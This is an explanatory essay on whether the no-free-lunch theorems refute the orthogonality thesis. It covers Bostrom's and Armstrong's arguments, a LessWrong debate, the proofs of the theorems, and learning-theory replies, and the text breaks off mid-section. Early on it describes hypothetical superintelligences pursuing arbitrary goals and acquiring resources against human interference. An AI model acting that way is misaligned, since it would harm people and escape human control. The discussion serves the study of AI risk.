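# Whether no-free-lunch theorems undermine the orthogonality thesis

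## The orthogonality thesis and the objection from the no-free-lunch theorem

The orthogonality thesis, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit on its ultimate goals, so a very capable machine could devote itself to curing disease or to counting grains of sand. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, a 1997 result in the mathematics of search, all search methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average over every possible problem. Some critics conclude from the theorem that no agent can be good at pursuing arbitrary goals, which would make the orthogonality thesis false.

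### Bostrom's thesis

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he pictured intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with each point representing a possible agent. He held that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which doesn't include wisdom or moral insight. An agent that is very good at working out how to turn a planet into paperclips is intelligent in this sense, even if it lacks both.

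The phrase "in principle" makes the thesis a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. "More or less" leaves room for exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

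Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple any agent that holds them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

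The thesis matters because a well-known argument about AI risk starts from it. Bostrom concludes that nobody can assume a superintelligence would have the values people tend to associate with great intelligence, such as curiosity, benevolence and detachment from material things. A superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi is just as possible and probably easier to build. He then adds a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would still have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The pi calculator would need matter and energy for its computers, and humans are made of matter and might interfere. Without orthogonality, the argument loses its first step, because if enough intelligence brought good values with it, developers could make an AI safe by making it smarter.

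The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ties the thesis to policy slightly differently in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He calls it a key premise of the claims that it is possible to build a nice AI and that it is possible to fail, in which case the AI will not become nice of its own accord. The thesis therefore also supports some optimism, which people on both sides of the argument tend to forget.

Critics of AI-risk scenarios have attacked the orthogonality thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls scenarios in which AI systems develop dangerous instrumental goals highly unrealistic, on the ground that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that the two developed together in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. A defender of the thesis can answer this biological objection by saying that machines need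 not come about the way animals did. The objection from the no-free-lunch theorem would be harder to answer, because if it is sound, capable agents with arbitrary goals are mathematically impossible, however they are built.

### A planner with a slot for the goal

The most direct argument for the thesis constructs a hypothetical agent from three parts: a world model that predicts the outcome of each action, a goal that ranks the predicted outcomes, and a planner that searches for the action whose outcome ranks highest. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* describes this design and points out that each part can easily be replaced. Replacing the goal "make paperclips" with "calculate digits of pi" leaves the world model just as accurate about physics and the planner just as effective. The result is an equally capable agent with a different final goal. Since the design doesn't depend on which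 goal is used, it seems to work for any goal.

Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for agents of this kind. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a one-sentence version from Yudkowsky in 2013 that omits the three parts. If a system can answer the purely factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips, connecting that answer to its motor output produces an agent that seeks paperclips. Anyone who denies that such an agent could be superintelligent then has to make the odd claim that a superintelligence could not answer that factual question.

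The best-known worked-out specification is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could. AIXI is incomputable, and its computable approximations need infeasible amounts of computing power, so we can infer little from it alone about agents that could exist in our universe. Armstrong tries to address this with a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like agent with some goal G must design a machine that could run in the real world and would achieve G. If it could succeed, then a capable real-world agent with goal G is possible, even though the designer itself is not. Anyone who denies the thesis must name a G for which the designer would fail, and for which a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail.

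That shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the designer would succeed for every G. Yudkowsky concedes that the existing specifications use huge amounts of computing power, but he replies that nobody has given a reason why agents that maximize worthwhile happiness should have efficient versions while agents that maximize paperclips have none.

Bostrom writes that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". The construction relies on this when it changes only the goal and keeps the same planner. According to the objection from the no-free-lunch theorem, a planner can be given any goal, but no planner could be good at pursuing whatever goal it is given.

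### Searching without knowing the function

The theorem is about objective functions. An objective function is a rule f that gives every candidate solution x in a set X a score in a set Y. (The term belongs to the mathematics; "final goal" belongs to agents, and whether the two amount to the same thing is one of the points in dispute.)

For example, *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) reports an attempt to optimize the chocolate chip cookie. The candidate solutions were recipes, and the scores were people's ratings. No formula turns a list of ingredients into a rating, so the only way to evaluate a recipe was to bake it and ask people to rate it. After 144 experiments, chefs, raters and a machine optimizer had arrived at highly rated cookies that no one had quite expected. The ones in California had much less sugar, and the ones in Pittsburgh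 contained cayenne.

This is black-box search, in which the only way to learn about f is to try points and see their scores. Each trial of a new point is one evaluation. In a paper on Vizier, Google's internal service for such problems, Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) remark that any sufficiently complex system acts as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand".

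A sensible cook does better than someone who picks cookie recipes at random. If a batch is slightly too sweet, the cook tries a little less sugar next time, assuming that similar recipes taste similar. That is a good assumption for real cookies. But if one gram of sugar more or less could turn a wonderful cookie into a terrible one, with no pattern to it, the cook's method would do no better than picking at random.

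Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked what happens when all such worlds count equally. In one sentence, their answer is that, averaged uniformly over all functions from X to Y, all black-box search methods that never repeat a point perform equally. Say there are ten possible recipes and ratings run from one to five. Then there are 5^10 possible tables of ratings, or 9,765,625. The cook's method gains on the tables where neighbouring recipes get similar ratings, and on the rest it loses exactly as much as it gained. Their own example is starker. One would expect a method that climbs toward higher scores to beat a method that descends toward lower ones when the aim is to find the highest score. Over all functions together, it doesn't. (The exact statement and the proof come in the next section.)

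### "Goal-completeness" and the random action generator

The clearest version of the objection to orthogonality appeared in a comment thread on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, which Liron Shapira posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2023. A universal Turing machine is a computer that can run any other computer's program. By analogy, Shapira calls an AI goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future toward that goal. He expected AI to converge on this design for much the same reason that electronics converged on general-purpose chips. Manufacturers once built a special circuit for each video game, but now even a toothbrush contains a small computer that runs a program.

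A commenter replied that the concept doesn't make sense when examined rigorously. The commenter argued that a goal specifies a function to optimize, and that all optimization algorithms do equally well when averaged across all functions. No system could therefore achieve arbitrary goals better, on average, than any other, and a superintelligence would do no better than a generator of random actions. On this view, most goals are noise, people care about only a tiny subset, and progress in AI consists of biasing systems toward that subset.

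Another reader gave the standard answer that the theorem is irrelevant in a world like ours, where only some of the conceivable states ever occur. The commenter had a good reply. In this use of the theorem, the possible states of the world make up the set X, the things that receive scores. Physics may well restrict X, but the average is taken over all the ways of assigning value to those states, and physics doesn't restrict what an agent might value. A regular world can still contain an agent with a highly irregular goal, and the orthogonality thesis itself seems to imply this.

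Shapira answered that humans are already goal-complete, since you can give a person almost any goal and they will often bring the future closer to it. The commenter agreed, provided that "goal" means something easy to state in ordinary language. Most goals in the rigorous sense are more like a list of locations for every atom in the universe. Averaged over such goals, a human trying hard does no better than a monkey, and neither does better than chance.

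Similar reasoning appears outside that thread. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence in terms of solving unknown optimization problems with above-average performance, then raises and replies to the objection that the theorem seems to rule this out for any algorithm. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* reports that some people take the theorems to show that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about it are therefore overblown.

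The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun is among the most prominent recent users of the theorem. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that the no-free-lunch theorem refutes definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. It also argues that a system that divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for any one of them. LeCun had already called general intelligence an illusion on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him plainly wrong but granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree.

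None of this is yet an argument against the orthogonality thesis, because someone can think general intelligence is a confused concept and still believe that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals. LeCun himself said on the same podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are two different things, which is close to Bostrom's view. Using the theorem to show that the thesis is false takes some further steps, which it helps to number.

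### The objection in four premises

1. A final goal is an objective function, and pursuing the goal is search for points to which that function gives high scores.
2. Averaged over all such functions, no search method beats random search.
3. A general-purpose agent would have to beat random search on that average.
4. The orthogonality thesis needs such an agent.

Therefore the orthogonality thesis fails.

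The argument is valid, so a defender of the thesis has to reject at least one premise. Premise 2 is the only mathematical one. Premise 1 connects the mathematics to agents, and it has to refer to black-box search, the only kind the theorem covers. Premise 3 gives a requirement for being "general-purpose". The commenter supplied these three premises. Premise 4 is added here because the comment was about goal-completeness, a property of one system that accepts any goal, whereas Bostrom wrote about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible. A critic has to explain why Bostrom's claim requires goal-completeness.

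The next section, on what the theorem proves, tests premise 2. "Unknown objective functions and goals an agent can read" tests premise 1. Premise 3 takes three sections, one for each objection to it: that there is no reason to treat every goal as equally likely, that real goals are simple, and that the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence and evolution. "One capable agent for each goal, or one agent for every goal" tests premise 4 and the more modest objection that generality has drawbacks. The section on measuring intelligence addresses a worry that doesn't depend on the four premises, that "level of intelligence" may mean nothing until someone says which goals count.

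## What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Premise 2 of the objection is that no search method beats random search when averaged over all objective functions. The no-free-lunch theorem, which has a short proof, proves this under certain conditions. A critic using the theorem against the orthogonality thesis has to show that agents and goals meet those conditions.

### The model

Wolpert and Macready assume that X and Y are finite. They consider this a minor restriction because digital computers typically store a number in 32 or 64 bits. There are |Y|^|X| functions from X to Y, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of members of X and Y. Ten recipes therefore have 5^10 possible tables of ratings, and a hundred recipes have 5^100, a number with 70 digits.

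A search method is a rule that takes the record of past trials, each consisting of a point and its score, and returns a point not yet in the record. Given an empty record, the rule returns a first point x₁. It then uses x₁ and its score f(x₁) to choose x₂, and so on, with no other information about f.

This broad definition covers hill climbing, simulated annealing (which moves randomly at first and less so over time), evolutionary algorithms (which breed new candidates from the best ones so far), and randomized methods in general. It excludes branch and bound, which discards whole batches of candidates by reasoning about how a partial solution affects the final score, because that reasoning uses knowledge of f that didn't come from trials.

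Performance after m evaluations can be any function of the m scores obtained, such as the best score, the average score, or whether any score has passed some threshold. It can't depend on how long the computer took to choose the points.

### The theorem and a short proof

Let d = (y₁, …, yₘ) be some sequence of m scores, and let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that method a produces exactly this sequence in its first m evaluations of f. (For a method without randomness, the probability is either 0 or 1.) According to the theorem, for any two methods a and b,

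Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all |Y|^|X| functions. For methods without randomness, this means that a produces the sequence d on exactly as many functions as b does.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on m, but a counting argument also works. For a function to yield the sequence 2, 5, 1, it must have f(x₁) = 2, because the method's first point x₁ is the same for every function. Given that score, the method always goes to the same second point x₂, so the function must have f(x₂) = 5, and likewise f(x₃) = 1 at the third point. In general, m scores fix the function at m points, and the remaining |X| − m points can take any scores, so exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce the sequence. This number doesn't depend on the method, so any two methods produce the sequence on equally many functions, though usually not on the same ones.

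Divide by the total number of functions, and each sequence of m scores turns out to have probability |Y|^(−m), the same as if someone had rolled a fair die with |Y| sides m times. Under the uniform distribution, then, the scores already seen carry no information about the scores not yet seen. However promising the record looks, the next point is equally likely to have any score, and so is every other untried point. A clever rule has nothing to be clever about. English, in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, describes this as statistical independence between the process that selects the points and the values that it finds. (Wolpert had also proved a counterpart for learning from data, which comes up in the next section.)

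The theorem implies that any two methods have the same distribution of results across functions, not just the same average. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) states that, for any performance measure and any value k, method a achieves exactly k on as many functions as method b does. The two methods therefore also have the same median and the same results in their worst tenth of cases.

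A method that does no better than random search can still do well. Suppose the scores are finely graded and every function is equally likely. Wolpert and Macready's calculations then imply that the best score after m evaluations will be, on average, about m/(m + 1) of the way up the scale. Any method, including random search, therefore gets an average of 90 percent of the way up in nine evaluations. Search goes badly only when acceptable points are rare. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of evaluations needed to find one of n acceptable points, over all the ways of placing them, as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). With a million points, that is about ten evaluations if a tenth of the points are acceptable and about half a million if only one is.

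The commenter who compared a superintelligence to a generator of random actions was therefore assuming that few outcomes satisfy a typical goal, which the theorem doesn't prove. This assumption seems plausible for a goal that specifies the exact location of every atom, but it is less obvious for a function that gives every outcome a graded score.

### An example with eight functions

If three points, left, middle and right, can each score 0 or 1, there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions. The table shows the first two scores that two methods get on each function. One method always tries the right point and then the middle. The other is adaptive. It starts in the middle, then moves left after a 0 and right after a 1.

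| Scores at left, middle, right | Right, then middle | Middle, then left after a 0 or right after a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible pairs of scores appears twice in each column, matching the formula's value of 2^(3 − 2) = 2. Both methods find a 1 within two evaluations on six of the eight functions. Both fail on 0 0 0, which contains no 1. The fixed method also fails on 1 0 0, and the adaptive method on 0 0 1. Any other rule for choosing two different points will also succeed on six functions and fail on two.

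Now suppose someone knows that the scores never fall from left to right. That leaves four functions: 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1. Starting at the right finds a 1 at once on three of them, and starting at the left does so on only one. A 0 at the right also means that there is no 1 anywhere, so the search can stop. The figures are reversed on the other four functions, where starting at the right finds a 1 at once only on 1 0 1, and starting at the left does so on three.

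A method's better results on some functions are offset by worse results on others. Someone whose functions all rise from left to right does very well by starting at the right, and never meets the functions on which that method does worse.

### Performance as a fit between method and problems

Wolpert and Macready's geometric interpretation of the theorem explains how it can be true while some search methods work far better than others in practice. Each method is described by a list with one entry for each function in the table, in order. The entry is 1 if the method's first check finds a 1, and 0 otherwise. The list for starting at the right is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and the list for starting at the left is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Another list describes the world by giving the probability of each function.

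A method's chance of success is the inner product of its list and the world's list, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If every function has probability 1/8, both methods have a 1/2 chance of success. If the world contains only the four functions whose scores never fall from left to right, each with probability 1/4, starting at the right has a 3/4 chance of success and starting at the left has a 1/4 chance.

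The general formula has the same shape. The probability that method a achieves performance φ after m evaluations is

P(φ | a, m) = Σ P(f) · D(f, a, m),

where the sum runs over all functions, P(f) is the probability of meeting f, and D(f, a, m) is the probability that a achieves φ on f. As Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out, all the details of the method are in D and all the details of the world are in P(f). How well a method performs depends on how well the two are "aligned", a word that has nothing to do here with AI alignment.

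One can also think of each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each function. The uniform distribution's arrow points along the diagonal because all its entries are equal. Both methods' lists contain four 1s, so their arrows have the same length and make the same 45-degree angle with the diagonal. The no-free-lunch theorem, put geometrically, is that every method's arrow lies on a cone around the diagonal. If the world's distribution is not uniform, its arrow points off the diagonal and can be closer to some methods' arrows than to others.

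Wolpert and Macready's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced methods that do well on it, and Wolpert and Macready think these methods match the distribution of problems that the researchers care about, even though nobody has written that distribution down. Defenders of orthogonality should take seriously their warning that structure in a class of problems doesn't by itself favour any particular method. Somebody has to know what the structure is and build it into the method. For example, knowing that the scores in the table are "not random" doesn't help you decide whether to start at the left or at the right.

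### The exact condition for a tie

All methods tie when every possible function is equally likely, but they can also tie under other distributions. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that if the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods that never repeat a point perform equally on it, by every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, it also contains every function made by reshuffling that function's scores among the points.

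In the example, the set {0 0 1, 0 1 0, 1 0 0} is closed because moving the 1 to another position always gives another member of the set. Every method finds the 1 on its first evaluation in one case out of three. The set of functions whose scores never fall from left to right isn't closed, because it contains 0 0 1 but not 0 1 0. Starting at the right is an advantage on this set because functions like 0 1 0 are missing.

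Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) prove in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* why the result depends on reshuffling. If method a runs on a function f until it has tried every point, it produces a sequence of scores. By the counting argument, exactly one function h makes method b produce the same sequence. The scores of h are those of f rearranged, so h is a reshuffling of f. If the set of functions is closed under reshuffling, it also contains h, and each f in the set is matched with a different h on which b produces the same scores as a does on f. If some reshuffling is missing from the set, there are always two methods that differ on some performance measure, though the measure may be peculiar and the difference may be tiny.

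Igel and Toussaint extended the condition to functions that are not equally likely. They require any two functions that are reshufflings of each other to have the same probability, but other functions can differ in probability. Suppose each of the three points independently has a one in ten chance of scoring 1. The function 0 0 0 is then far more likely than 1 1 1, so the distribution is far from uniform. But 0 0 1, 0 1 0 and 1 0 0 are equally likely, as are the three functions with two 1s, so all methods still tie.

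This extension also corrects the intuition behind the proof, because the scores already seen can carry information about the unseen ones. Suppose exactly one of ten recipes deserves five stars, and each is equally likely to be the one. After three failures, each remaining recipe's chance rises from one in ten to one in seven. The scores still don't favour any untried recipe over another, which is enough for a tie.

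The extension helps the critic in principle, because an objector only has to claim that a goal is never more likely than its reshufflings, not that all goals are equally likely. But this is still a strong claim. It requires that a person who likes sweet cookies be no more likely than a person who gives out the same ratings regardless of what is in the cookies. Sets and distributions that meet the condition are extremely rare among all the possible ones, and the section on whether every goal is equally likely discusses how much that proves. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, treats the condition as the boundary of the theorem and asks when the averaging stops reflecting benchmark results.

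### Time, repeated points and worst cases

The theorem measures search effort only in evaluations. Wolpert and Macready exclude clock time from their results, so a method that calculates for a century before each evaluation counts the same as one that calculates for a second. Neither side can therefore use the theorem to show whether a capable agent with some goal would need more computing power than is feasible.

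The theorem also counts only new points. Many real search methods don't keep track of the points they have tried and may try the same one again, but Wolpert and Macready leave these repeats out of the count. If repeats count, methods are no longer equal, and even two kinds of random search can differ. On the eight functions, picking two different points at random finds a 1 with probability 3/4. Picking two points at random without remembering the first finds a 1 with probability only 2/3, because the second pick repeats the first a third of the time. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, prove more generally that, for any distribution of functions, going through the points in a random order without repeats can be expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen method that repeats points. Avoiding repeats also needs little memory or computation, since a computer can go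 through a list with little more than a counter.

Premise 2 is therefore strictly false if "random search" includes a searcher with no memory, because remembering past trials gives a small advantage even averaged over all problems. This gives a defender of orthogonality little support, because the set of possible plans is so large that a random searcher hardly ever tries the same plan twice.

The theorem also does not establish how two methods compare on any single function. Wolpert and Macready construct a case with three points and three possible scores, 1, 2 and 3. Method A starts at the first point, then moves to the second if it got a 1 or a 2 and to the third if it got a 3. Method B starts at the second point, then moves to the first if it got a 1 and to the third otherwise. After two evaluations, a method earns two marks for scores of 2 and 3, none for 1 and 2, and one for anything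 else.

On the function 1 2 3, method B earns two marks and A earns none, but A doesn't beat B by two on any function. The totals still balance over the 27 functions, as the theorem requires, because B wins by two marks on one function and by one on four others, while A wins by one on six. Wolpert and Macready wrote in 1997 that nobody knew how common such asymmetries were. Wolpert speculated in 2020 that these asymmetries might one day justify some habits that nearly all researchers share, such as choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data.

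In the theorem's setting, no method can be guaranteed to find the top score before it has tried every point, because for every method there is a function whose only top score is at the last point the method tries. Going down a list therefore has as good a worst-case guarantee as any other method. The alignment researcher David Dalrymple, in a comment in the discussion of AISafety.info's article on the theorems, takes this to be their real lesson. He says that under worst-case assumptions the problem is "so easy it's trivial", because brute force already meets the standard. Making progress requires judging methods by their average performance, which is harder. An average needs a distribution over functions, and the theorem provides no reason to choose the uniform one.

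### Infinite domains

Everything so far assumes that X and Y are finite. If X is infinite, such as the set of all numbers between 0 and 1, it is unclear what "averaged uniformly over all functions" means, and most versions of the theorem fail. Auger and Teytaud (2007) proved in *Continuous lunches are free!* that the natural extension fails even for countably infinite domains such as the whole numbers, although a weaker form holds.

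*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) identifies two kinds of random function on the interval from 0 to 1 for which all search methods perform equally well. In the first, the value at each point is drawn independently from the same distribution, so even the values at very close points are unrelated. In the second, the function is constant, so it doesn't matter where a method searches.

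They then also required the values to have finite variance and the random function to be measurable, which roughly means that it is regular enough to integrate. Under these conditions, all methods tie only if the function is constant. If all methods tie, a method that tries 0.5 and then 0.500001 must have the same odds as one that tries 0.5 and then 0.9, so every pair of points must be equally correlated, however close together they are. But for a measurable random function, the correlation approaches 1 as the points get closer. It must then be 1 for every pair, which makes the function constant.

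This result may help defenders of orthogonality, since physical quantities seem continuous, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the proof requires a tie on every performance measure. Alabert and colleagues leave open what happens if only the best value found counts, which is the measure that matters most in optimization. Second, the failure may come from the use of probability. Rowe and colleagues prove a version without probabilities that also holds for infinite sets, for methods that search the whole domain as efficiently as possible. Closure under permutation is again the exact condition. They argue that we learn more from the negative results about the probabilistic framework than about whether the underlying symmetry exists.

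The critic doesn't need infinite domains, because an agent with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many outcomes and degrees of success. The 1997 theorem therefore covers the agent's goals if those goals are black-box functions.

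## Unknown objective functions and goals an agent can read

The 1997 theorem covers agents' goals only if an agent has to find out what satisfies its goal by trying things and seeing how they score. Premise 1 of the objection assumes this. But an agent built from a world model, a planner and a goal has the goal in memory and can reason from it before it acts, rather than discovering it by trial.

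### The safe

A safe with a six-digit lock has a million possible combinations, and only one opens it. By the formula in the last section, someone who learns only whether each attempt worked will need about 500,000 attempts on average, whatever order they try the combinations in. But an agent whose final goal is that the dial should read 271828 needs only one attempt, and it would still need only one if it had any of the other 999,999 goals of this kind.

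This doesn't contradict the theorem. The counting argument in the last section depended on a method's first point being the same for every function. An agent that reads its goal can choose its first point based on the goal, so it isn't a search method in the theorem's sense. In the table of eight functions, a black-box method finds a 1 on its first try for exactly four functions, whichever point it tries. An agent that can read the function finds a 1 on its first try for seven, failing only on 0 0 0, which has none. These counts give equal weight to every possible function, including the irregular ones.

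Culberson (1998), in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, illustrates the theorem's setting with a scene from the film *UHF*. A blind man on a park bench gives a Rubik's cube a random twist, holds it up to his friend and asks "Is this it?" The friend says no, and the man twists again. Culberson's proof of the theorem puts an adversary inside the black box, who makes up a random score each time the searcher tries a new point, so no way of choosing points can help. If the agent could read its goal, the adversary would have to write down the whole function before the agent's first move and could no longer make up scores during the search.

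Knowledge of the objective function also comes in degrees. Culberson uses the example of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected points have the same colour. The searcher submits an order for the points, a simple procedure colours them in that order, and the box returns the number of colours used. At one extreme, the searcher knows only that it must minimize some function of bit strings. This is blind search, and the theorem applies. A searcher that knows it faces a colouring problem but can't see the network can still learn something, because points that received the same colour can't be connected. At the other extreme, a searcher that can see the network can work out an optimal colouring and submit an order that produces it. This takes only one evaluation, although the computation may be infeasible.

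Wolpert and Macready anticipated part of this reply. They point out that even a fully specified function is "effectively unknown" in some respects, since nobody can see at a glance where its best score is. They add that practitioners usually run the same algorithm on every travelling salesman problem of a certain kind, as if they didn't know which one they had. This is a fair description of a practitioner who ignores the map. But nothing forces an agent to ignore it, and branch and bound, which does use such information, falls outside the theorem by their own definition. What the agent still doesn't know after reading the map is a matter of calculation, which the theorem doesn't count. (Goals that an agent can read but can't feasibly work out are a separate difficulty, and "One capable agent for each goal, or one agent for every goal" deals with them. The next section deals with goals too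 complex to store.)

### The part of the problem that the goal leaves out

An agent that wants the money inside the safe is worse off than the agent that wants 271828 on the dial. It can read its goal perfectly well, but the goal doesn't mention the combination. To separate what the two agents know, write the objective function as

f(x) = u(w(x)),

where x is a plan, w(x) is the outcome if the agent carries out x, and u is the value that the agent's goal gives to that outcome. The agent that cares about the dial knows both u and w. The thief knows u but not w.

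The LessWrong commenter held physics fixed and averaged over values, u, but the agent already has u. The objector's best answer is to apply the argument to w, which determines which actions lead to which outcomes. An agent still has to learn w, and learning has its own no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert published before the one about search.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the no-free-lunch result with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, each either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. The other two could both be tasty, both be bad, or be one of each in either order, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one of the four, right about one kind in two, and wrong about both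 in one. A learner that expects more bad oatmeal therefore does no better, averaged over the four possibilities, than one that expects the remaining kinds to be tasty.

The general theorem concerns a finite set of points, each with one of two labels. A learner sees the labels of some points and predicts the rest, and only its mistakes on the rest count. Every learner gets half of these unseen points wrong on average, when all possible labellings of the set are weighted equally. This holds for suitable measures of error, such as counting each prediction as right or wrong. If the points are actions and the labels record whether an action opens the safe, the theorem seems to apply to the thief. It could then learn nothing from past experience with locks about combinations it hasn't tried.

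### Anti-cross-validation and Hume

Wolpert's own example compares two scientists choosing between prediction methods. The first uses cross-validation, holding back part of the data, training several methods on the rest, and keeping the one that best predicts the held-back part. The second has the same methods and data but keeps the one that predicts worst, which Wolpert calls anti-cross-validation. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, so each counts as a learner under the theorem. Averaged over all possible worlds, they do equally well on new data.

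Wolpert grants that it is hard to produce an actual case in which the second scientist wins. He also finds it odd that scientists argue about nearly every other assumption built into a learning method, such as a preference for smooth functions or short programs, but never about testing on held-back data. Such testing must suit the world in some way, but nobody has managed to write down how.

This is close to David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone can't justify it, because a world whose regularities stop tomorrow involves no contradiction. Experience can't either, because an argument from past successes already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch results as mathematical versions of the point about logic. Those results alone don't address the point about experience,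 so they don't establish full scepticism.

Some no-free-lunch results don't use a uniform average over worlds, so a defender can't answer the objector just by rejecting that average. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and tries to predict each next digit. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct. Belot assigns no probabilities to the sequences. He proves that every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning you could number them first, second, third and so on, and fails on uncountably many. He also proves that no method succeeds on every sequence that some rival predicts successfully, so choosing a method means choosing which kinds of sequence to predict well.

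### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a rule that turns data alone into predictions must have an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favour some explanations of the data over others. They deny that all such rules are equally good. They think Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution over worlds and hasn't. Under that distribution, past data carry no information about unseen data, so it isn't surprising that all methods perform equally well on average.

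Their main point is that many standard methods take two inputs, data and a model. The model is a set of candidate explanations, and whoever uses the method chooses it to fit what they know about the problem. One can ask how well such a method does with a given model, but it makes little sense to ask whether it works in the universe at large.

A simple form of cross-validation trains m methods on half of n examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. If the examples come independently from one fixed source, the expected error rate of the chosen method exceeds that of the best method by at most √(log m / n). With a hundred methods and 10,000 examples, this is about two percentage points. By the same mathematics, keeping the method that makes the most mistakes gives an expected error rate close to that of the worst method.

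The formula is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, every one of the hundred methods is wrong about half the time on new points, so coming close to the best of them doesn't help. The dispute is about what the formula justifies. Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type count mistakes on all points, including those already seen, and don't support a claim about unseen points without an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the two ways of counting nearly agree in most practical cases.

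They admit that someone still has to justify the model. That justification will probably rest on earlier learning, which rested on its own assumptions, and so on, which leads back to Hume's problem of induction. A later paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), similarly argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification. So the objector is right that every learner makes assumptions about the world that it can't prove. This would matter a great deal if the orthogonality thesis said that some agent could learn in every possible world.

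### One world and many goals

Possible worlds and final goals can be pictured as the rows and columns of a grid. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning compares learners by their average performance over the rows. The orthogonality thesis is that in a single row, the world we live in, capable agents are possible with more or less any final goal.

In the objector's worst case, w is a completely random function, so each untried plan is equally likely to lead to any outcome, whatever the agent has seen. An agent that wants to cure malaria and an agent that wants paperclips will both be helpless, and equally so if the same number of outcomes would satisfy each. In such a world there is no intelligence to combine with any goal. Now suppose the world is regular and the malaria agent's assumptions suit it. The paperclip agent can make the same assumptions, since they are about parasites, steel and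 human behaviour and are just as accurate when used for a different goal.

The learning theorem therefore gives no reason why one goal should be harder to pursue than another. An objector would need a further argument, and a reasonable one is that different goals depend on different facts, and agents tend to learn the facts they need. A machine that has only ever baked cookies may know very little about safes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar point about animals. If an agent's world model were always shaped by the goal it had while learning, a designer couldn't swap the goal and expect the agent to stay equally capable.

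### Exploring before the goal arrives

Researchers have tested this worry mathematically in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked whether an agent could learn enough about a world to serve any goal before it knew what the goal was. Their world has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state and action at every step.

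The method has four steps:

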